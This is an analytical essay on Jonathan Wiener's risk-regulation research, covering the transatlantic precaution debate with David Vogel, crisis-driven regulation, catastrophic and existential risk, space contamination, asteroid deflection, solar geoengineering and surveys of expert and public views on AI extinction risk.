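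Fabry and Garbasso (2014), in a synthesis also titled *The Reality of Precaution*, concluded from the book that claims of a more precautionary Europe rest largely on stereotypes. That is a fair description of claims about regulation as a whole, but it is less fair to people who were talking about food, chemicals or climate change, where the book's own case studies support the claim.

### The dispute with David Vogel

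The best-known defence of the opposite view is *The Politics of Precaution* (2012) by David Vogel, a political scientist at Berkeley. Vogel argued that American regulation was generally stricter until about 1990 and that European regulation has been stricter since. On some risks the two sides had changed places, a pattern he called a "flip-flop". His evidence was a series of cases about food, air pollution, chemicals and consumer safety. Wiener disagreed with the thesis but endorsed the book, writing that "one must contend with Vogel's argument".

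Wiener replied in 2013, first alone and then with his co-editors and the political scientist Brendon Swedlow. The joint reply, *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (2013), found that the two books mostly agreed where they covered the same risks. Both report greater European precaution since 1990 on beef hormones, genetically modified food, chemicals and climate change, and both reject the idea that Americans and Europeans have fixed attitudes to risk. The books differed on mad cow disease, where Wiener and his colleagues thought the United States had been stricter, notably in refusing blood from donors who might carry the human form.

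Wiener and Vogel disagree mainly about how far Vogel's cases represent regulation in general. Only five of the 100 sampled risks followed the flip-flop pattern. Vogel answered that he was writing about important risks to health and safety caused by business, which is why he left out terrorism and infected blood. In *The politics of precaution, and the reality* (2013), Wiener replied that this limit was arbitrary and hard to apply, since farms, feed companies and blood banks all played a part in spreading the disease. He and his colleagues roughly counted at least 80 sampled risks that businesses had caused, directly or indirectly. These included all five flip-flops, so the share that followed the pattern rose only from 5% to 6%.

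That count deals with "caused by business" but not with "important", because the sample gives an obscure workplace hazard the same weight as climate change. Wiener and his colleagues thought it "highly implausible" that weighting the risks would rescue Vogel's thesis, because the few flip-flops would have to matter many times more than everything else. They were too confident, since a handful of risks can account for most of the deaths, costs or political attention. Their stronger reply is that smoking and fine particles kill more people than anything else in either book, and that the United States became relatively stricter on both. The evidence favours Wiener if importance means deaths, but Vogel has a better case if it means political prominence, as his definition partly allows.

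The 5% figure also understates the movement in Vogel's direction, because a risk can move towards Europe without a complete reversal. In the table, 21 risks moved towards Europe and 14 moved the other way. In 2005 Hammitt, Wiener and their colleagues called their results "weakly consistent" with Vogel's hypothesis and saw suggestive evidence of a slight trend after 1989. By 2013 the emphasis was on the lack of a significant shift. Both descriptions fit the data, which show a small net movement towards Europe that could be due to chance.

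Vogel and Wiener also disagree about what caused the shift. Vogel attributed it to changes in public opinion, political leaders' preferences and the criteria for making policy, including the American use of benefit-cost analysis. Wiener and his colleagues pointed out that the timing of benefit-cost analysis does not fit. American presidents had required it at least a decade before 1990, and the European Union adopted a version of it from 2001, which should have restrained Europe in the later period. Wiener and Rogers (2002), in *Comparing Precaution in the United States and Europe*, had already considered five general explanations, including trade protection and differences between legal systems, and found that none fully fitted the pattern. Wiener and his colleagues argue instead that precaution depends on the particular crises, institutions and people involved in each risk, but this explanation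 could fit almost any pattern, so it predicts little.

### Histories of crises: *Policy Shock*

Wiener studied how particular crises shape regulation, working with three colleagues then at Duke: the historian Edward Balleisen, the environmental economist Lori Bennear and the law professor Kimberly Krawiec. Their book *Policy Shock* combines essays on economics, psychology and politics with ten case studies of offshore oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises in the United States, Europe and Japan. The *Introduction* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) begins with recent shocks such as the 2008 financial crash and the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout in the Gulf of Mexico.

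The idea that disasters produce regulation is old. Balleisen (2014), in *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, gives nineteenth-century examples, including safety rules that followed mining and railway accidents. In a presentation of the project, Wiener (2014) said that crises "sometimes" lead to new regulation. A crisis is more likely to do so when it surprises people, since they judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example, and when there are identifiable victims and someone to blame. How surprising a crisis is depends on the usual level of risk, so a plane crash may cause more outcry where flying is very safe, while a steady toll of road deaths causes little.

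Public outcry can lead to very different government responses. Those in the book range from cosmetic changes that hide inaction to stricter standards, disclosure rules, new financial incentives and reorganised agencies. Countries can also react to the same event in opposite ways. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, Germany decided to close all its nuclear plants, while France continued to rely on nuclear power.

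Stricter rules adopted after a disaster are not always better. *Economic analysis, risk regulation, and the dynamics of policy regret* (Bennear, 2017) examines the common reaction that officials should have done more. For example, after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, investigators found that engineers had designed the levees for "standard" hurricanes, not the most severe ones.

Regret alone does not prove that the earlier decision was wrong. Suppose a stronger levee costs $2 billion and would prevent $20 billion of damage in a flood that has a 5% chance of happening during the levee's life. The expected benefit is $1 billion, so declining to build it is reasonable, even though everyone will regret it if the flood comes. If the chance was really 20%, the expected benefit was $4 billion and officials made a mistake. After a disaster, governments therefore need to find out whether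 they misjudged the odds or were unlucky. *Policy Shock* suggests permanent bodies of expert investigators, which can establish the causes before politicians settle on a remedy.

In the concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) compare their cases with a large literature on disasters and regulation. The conditions they and Wiener describe are plausible, but ten histories are too few to measure how much each condition matters.

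### What each method can show

A finding has internal validity if it is right about the case studied, and external validity if it also holds for other cases. Case studies are usually better at establishing internal validity. *Risk vs. Risk* could follow a measure from its purpose to its side effects and look for a better alternative, but its chosen examples could not show how often regulation backfires. Vogel's cases have the same limitation.

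A random sample can support a general claim, within a margin of error. Five flip-flops out of 100 are compatible with a true share of about 2% to 11% of the risks on the list. But the researchers scored the text of rules, not their enforcement or results. A country with strict rules and lax inspectors would therefore look precautionary, and the scores do not show whether precaution saved lives or was worth its cost.

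Histories of crises can show how officials interpreted an event and why they chose one response over another. But every case in *Policy Shock* starts with a disaster, so the book cannot show how much regulation would have changed without one. Showing that would require comparing its cases with similar countries or industries that had no disaster, and with accidents that the public soon forgot.

Wiener and his colleagues have tried to study risk regulation both broadly and in detail. By 2013, they and their collaborators were studying a smaller representative sample of 30 risks in more depth, to test explanations they could not test with the scores alone.

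## Catastrophic risks that allow no learning from experience

*Policy Shock* is about governments learning from disasters. Wiener has also written about disasters that might leave nobody to learn from them, such as the extinction of humanity. He raised the problem in a 2005 book review, developed it in a 2016 article, and has since discussed it in relation to space travel and solar geoengineering.

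### The 2005 review

Wiener (2005) reviewed two books in one article in the *Journal of Policy Analysis and Management*. In *Collapse*, the biologist Jared Diamond described societies that exhausted their forests and other resources, such as Easter Island. In *Catastrophe*, Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, examined events that could kill everyone. His four main cases were an asteroid strike, abrupt climate change, an attack with an engineered pathogen, and a particle accelerator accident that would turn the Earth into a small lump. Posner did not consider even the 1918 influenza a true catastrophe, although it killed 20 to 40 million people.

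Wiener thought Diamond's danger was easier to manage than Posner's. When a resource runs short, its price usually rises, and people have time to agree on rules for using it. Posner's disasters may come without such warning, a problem Wiener called the "tragedy of the uncommons". Diamond had mostly chosen societies that collapsed, so he could not test what distinguished them from societies that coped.

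Posner used benefit-cost analysis to argue for precautions, which interested Wiener because people usually associate the method with opposition to regulation. Posner valued each life at $50,000 and assumed a loss of 12 billion lives, made up of the 6 billion people then alive and an arbitrary 6 billion of their descendants. These figures put the cost of extinction at $600 trillion. The US government used about $7 million per life when it assessed health rules. At that value, the lives of the 6 billion people then alive would be worth $42 quadrillion, 70 times Posner's total for all 12 billion.

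The choice of value determines how much prevention is worth. If a disaster has a one-in-100-million chance of happening each year, eliminating that risk is worth $6 million a year on Posner's figure and $420 million a year on the higher figure.

Posner chose the low value of life because people seem willing to pay almost nothing to avoid very unlikely events, and because he wanted to show that precautions were worthwhile even at that value. Economic theory does not support the low value, as Posner recognised. Someone who would pay $7 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death values their life at $7 million. They should pay about 70 cents to avoid a chance ten times smaller, which implies the same value. Wiener concluded that Posner had understated the case for protection. Neither total includes the loss of humanity itself, beyond the individual deaths.

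Wiener still had two worries about acting on such calculations. One was how to rank the dangers. The number of possible disasters grows as an analyst considers less likely ones. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, ranking becomes impossible, because a one-in-a-thousand chance and a one-in-a-trillion chance both give an infinite expected loss. But dismissing scenarios that seem implausible could repeat the neglect that Posner complained about.

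Wiener proposed multiplying a risk's probability by its damage, with an allowance for risk aversion, and asking whether the result justifies the cost of prevention. This test requires a finite value for extinction and at least a rough probability. Posner said he could not assign a probability to abrupt climate change, so the test would not have helped him assess that risk.

Posner also feared that false alarms would make the public stop paying attention, while Diamond thought any sensitive warning system would produce some. *Crying wolf*, a working paper from the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, reports that people hesitate to warn of a danger for fear of harming their reputations, especially when the evidence is speculative or nobody else is warning of it. The paper also reports this reluctance among local policymakers and AI researchers, and suggests letting experts give warnings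 anonymously.

Wiener also worried that preventing one catastrophe could cause another. An attempt to deflect an asteroid might break it into several pieces that are more likely to hit the Earth. A tax on greenhouse gases might push countries towards an energy source with its own small chance of disaster. He thought it would be "ironic and mistaken" to correct the neglect of unlikely disasters with remedies that could cause other unlikely disasters nobody had examined. As with the side effects of ordinary regulation, he did not present this danger as a reason to do nothing.

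### The tragedy of the uncommons

Wiener spoke at the Future of Humanity Institute's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. He set out the full argument in *The tragedy of the uncommons* (2016), published in a special issue of *Global Policy* on why societies ignore looming disasters. He also presented it in a public lecture at Cambridge, which the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk summarises under the same title.

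In a tragedy of the commons such as overfishing, each crew gains by catching more, but together the crews deplete the stock. Societies can overcome this problem by learning from experience and organising collective action. The tragedy of the uncommons is that people misperceive and mismanage rare catastrophic risks because they lack that experience. Wiener identifies three causes.

The first is the lack of a memorable example, since the disaster has never happened. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, describes a milder version of this problem, in which people on flood plains refuse flood insurance even at heavily subsidised prices. Robert Kates, who studied them in 1962, thought they could not picture floods that had never occurred and treated recent floods as the worst possible.

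The second cause is numbness to mass death. People often respond more strongly to one identified victim than to very large numbers of victims. The article cites two studies co-written by the psychologist Paul Slovic, one about donations to identified and statistical victims and the other about "compassion fade" in environmental conservation. Neither is about officials deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction, so Wiener's extension of the idea to them is plausible but only indirectly supported.

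The third cause is weak deterrence. Suppose a company with $1 billion in assets runs a one-in-1,000 risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can lose only what it owns, so its expected liability is $1 million. It would refuse to spend $10 million to eliminate the risk, although doing so would spare the public $1 billion in expected damage. A global catastrophe might also destroy the courts and insurers that would make the company pay. Weak deterrence applies only to risks that people create, so it cannot explain the neglect of asteroids.

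Wiener argues that for rare catastrophes the best reason for precaution is the inability to learn from experience, rather than uncertainty about the danger, which people who favour precaution usually cite. Suppose a product has a 1% chance of being harmful, in which case it would do $1 billion of damage a year for a century unless it was withdrawn. If people noticed the harm and withdrew the product after a year, the expected loss would be $10 million. If they could never correct the mistake, it would be $1 billion. The uncertainty is the same in both cases, so the extra $990 million comes from the inability to correct the mistake.

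By this argument, a government can sensibly approve and monitor a medicine with uncertain side effects while refusing an experiment with a tiny chance of killing everyone. But learning is a matter of degree. Wiener had pointed out in 2005 that scientists can study past asteroid strikes and climate shifts, though not the accelerator accident. Smaller accidents and near misses can also provide some evidence. The argument also doesn't determine how much precaution to take, because the remedy may itself carry a catastrophic risk that allows no learning.

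### Whether experts worry more than the public

The public is often more alarmed than experts about vivid, familiar dangers. Wiener suggests that the opposite is true of rare catastrophes, presumably because experts can work out a danger from theory while most people need an example.

Slovic's other research weighs against this claim. In 2005 Wiener acknowledged findings by Slovic, Elke Weber and others that people sometimes neglect routine risks and exaggerate rare ones they dread. Mandel's *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception* (2023) cites a 1981 study by Slovic and colleagues in which the public ranked the risk of nuclear disaster much higher than experts did.

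Wiener could reply that nuclear disaster has a well-known precedent in Hiroshima. His claim would then apply only to risks with no vivid precedent, and it is hard to say which risks those are. He thought that films made asteroid strikes seem silly, but films may also give people a vivid picture of a danger they have not experienced.

Extinction caused by AI has no precedent, so it is a fairer test. Mandel reports median estimates from a study by Karger and colleagues. The study also included "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-range questions.

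| Group | Number of people | Median chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 32 | 3% |
| Experts on other existential risks | 48 | 2% |
| College graduates | 912 | 2% |
| Superforecasters | 89 | 0.38% |

AI specialists gave the highest figure, but by only one percentage point, and they disagreed among themselves more than the other experts or the superforecasters did. The superforecasters, who are arguably the most expert at forecasting, gave a much lower figure than the college graduates. Mandel concludes that experts and the public broadly agree about AI, which does not fit Wiener's claim.

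Broader surveys suggest the opposite of Wiener's claim. The Pew Research Center report *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClean et al., 2025) found that 51% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 15% of AI experts. It also found that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. These questions do not measure fear of catastrophe. Results also depend on which experts are surveyed. In an earlier survey of 305 technologists, executives and academics that Mandel cites, 37% were more concerned than excited about technological change by 2035, and 18% were more excited than concerned.

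On this evidence, AI does not fit the rule that experts worry more than the public. The figures are from 2025 or earlier, and opinions may have changed as AI has advanced. The rule may still hold for dangers that get less publicity. Testing the rule properly would require asking experts and the public the same questions about several rare catastrophes.

### Contamination and asteroids

*Interplanetary Risk Regulation* (Wiener and Hamilton, 2025) applies the idea to space. Wiener told Duke Law that a small mistake in space could cause an extinction, and "we don't get a second chance". His co-author, Chase Hamilton, is a Duke law graduate who practises space law and policy, a subject Wiener teaches.

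Their first case is biological contamination. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty requires governments to avoid "harmful contamination" of other worlds and adverse changes to the Earth from extraterrestrial matter, but it does not define "harmful". Contamination of other worlds is much more likely than contamination of the Earth, because life is so plentiful here. In 2019, for example, an Israeli spacecraft crashed on the Moon and spilled tardigrades, hardy microscopic animals that might survive there in a dormant state. An alien microbe that reached the Earth, however, could be catastrophic if it caused disease or disrupted ecosystems.

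NASA quarantined the Apollo 11 astronauts for several weeks in 1969 in case they had brought back lunar organisms. But when their capsule landed in the ocean, the recovery team opened the hatch to rescue them from rough seas and rising heat, which released the capsule's air. Wiener and Hamilton think the team put the safety of three celebrated people ahead of protecting everyone from a small risk, which fits the claim about numbness. The decision looks reasonable to anyone who thought the Moon was lifeless. The astronomer Carl Sagan had put the chance of bringing back lunar organisms at perhaps 1%. On that estimate, the decision is defensible only if such organisms would almost certainly have been harmless.

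The treaty may also fail to cover a more likely danger, which is life from Earth that changes in space and returns. Fungi that travelled to the Russian space station Mir on astronauts' bodies became resistant to doses of radiation that would kill a person. If organisms like these came back and did damage, a lawyer could argue that they were not "extraterrestrial matter".

National rules have gaps as well. COSPAR, an international scientific committee, publishes detailed guidelines, but they bind no one until governments adopt them. NASA's rules cover private companies only if the agency writes them into a contract. The Federal Aviation Administration licenses launches and re-entries, but says it does not generally supervise what private crews do in between.

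The second case is asteroid defence. Astronomers in many countries share their observations, and Wiener and Hamilton consider the detection of dangerous objects largely effective. In 2022 NASA carried out the first asteroid deflection test. This record fits poorly with the theory of neglect, since nobody has lived through a civilisation-threatening impact. Smaller events, such as the 2013 meteor over Chelyabinsk, Russia, which injured about 1,500 people, may have supplied the missing example.

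Deflection also creates a countervailing risk, because anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth could push one towards it, deliberately or by accident while mining. Suppose asteroids big enough to end civilisation hit the Earth once in 100 million years. A deflection system that prevented all of these impacts but had a one-in-10-million chance each year of causing one would make the total risk ten times higher. Wiener and Hamilton list possible safeguards, including limits on who can obtain the technology, but these could delay a mission to stop a natural impact.

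Current law discourages some useful missions. A country that tried to deflect an asteroid and only partly succeeded would be liable for the resulting damage on Earth, even if it was not at fault. Treaties also prohibit nuclear explosions in space. Using one against an asteroid would probably require the UN Security Council to override those treaties, and any of its five permanent members could veto that.

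Wiener and Hamilton propose new international institutions that would assess collision threats, review plans to move asteroids and regulate deflection technology. They do not expect all of these to be created at once. The case for filling present gaps, such as the supervision of private missions, is much firmer than the case for institutions to serve Mars settlements, which do not exist. Wiener and Hamilton say little about how rival powers would come to accept a common regulator.

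### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering, which Wiener calls solar radiation modification, would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, adding a second change to the climate while leaving greenhouse gases in the air. *Multi-Risk Governance of Solar Radiation Modification* (Wiener, Felgenhauer and Borsuk, 2025) compares three methods. Tyler Felgenhauer works with Wiener and Borsuk at the Duke Center on Risk.

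| Method | How it would work | Some of its risks |
|---|---|---|
| Stratospheric aerosols | Reflective particles in the upper atmosphere imitate the cooling effect of a large volcanic eruption | Acid rain and slower recovery of the ozone layer |
| Marine cloud brightening | Ships spray sea salt into the lower atmosphere | Changes in neighbouring countries' rainfall |
| Space sunshade | A screen almost a million miles from Earth deflects a little sunlight | A race for the one suitable location, and slow replacement if the screen fails |

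They cite an estimate, covering the physical side effects of aerosols, that cooling the world by 1°C in 2080 would prevent about 400,000 deaths a year from heat and cold, while ozone loss and acid rain would cause about 26,000.

The estimate omits the political dangers, which could be far worse. Countries might fight over who sets the world's temperature. Governments might also cut emissions less because they were relying on geoengineering, although studies disagree about this. If a country started a large program and then stopped while greenhouse gas levels were still high, the planet would warm very quickly, an effect called "termination shock".

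No treaty deals with all of these risks. The climate agreements barely address reflecting sunlight. The ozone treaties might cover damage to the ozone layer, and another convention might cover acid rain. A single regulator could weigh everything together, but it would take years to create, would concentrate power and could magnify any mistake. Wiener and his colleagues prefer to start by coordinating the existing bodies.

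They propose regular international assessments of the science and policy options, and a shared monitoring system. Monitoring could detect a country's preparations before it acted, measure the effects of any deployment and help establish whether geoengineering had caused a later drought or flood. It would also let governments learn while a program was still small. Volcanic eruptions provide some evidence too. Geoengineering therefore allows more learning than an extinction would, although nobody could safely test termination shock at full scale.

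Wiener and his colleagues think both supporters and opponents of geoengineering could accept these steps. They leave open whether governments should ban deployment, suspend it or allow it, and who should decide.

Duncan McLaren, a critic of solar geoengineering, objects to comparing its risks with those of climate change. He accepts that the comparison can look like common sense but thinks it can also frame the debate so that only one conclusion is possible. If an analyst describes climate change as a threat to human existence, almost any remedy will seem safer.

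To critics who want wider participation, Wiener and his colleagues reply that their method identifies the people each policy would affect, and so whose voices to include. This does not answer the complaint about framing. The same three researchers give a better answer in SRM360's *Risk-Risk Analysis*, where they treat a comparison of the climate with and without geoengineering as only a simple first version. A fuller analysis would include emissions cuts, adaptation and removing carbon dioxide from the air. McLaren's objection is strong against the simple version but would be much weaker if analysts actually carried out the fuller one.

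### Artificial general intelligence

Wiener has also written about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. His co-author, Arden Rowell, is a legal scholar whose earlier work examined how regulators should treat possible extreme benefits. Duke's publications database lists Wiener and Rowell (2025), *Artificial General Intelligence and Existential Risk: Lessons from Climate Change Policy*, as accepted in 2025. Only this listing seems to be available, without a journal name or abstract, so the lessons they draw are not yet clear.
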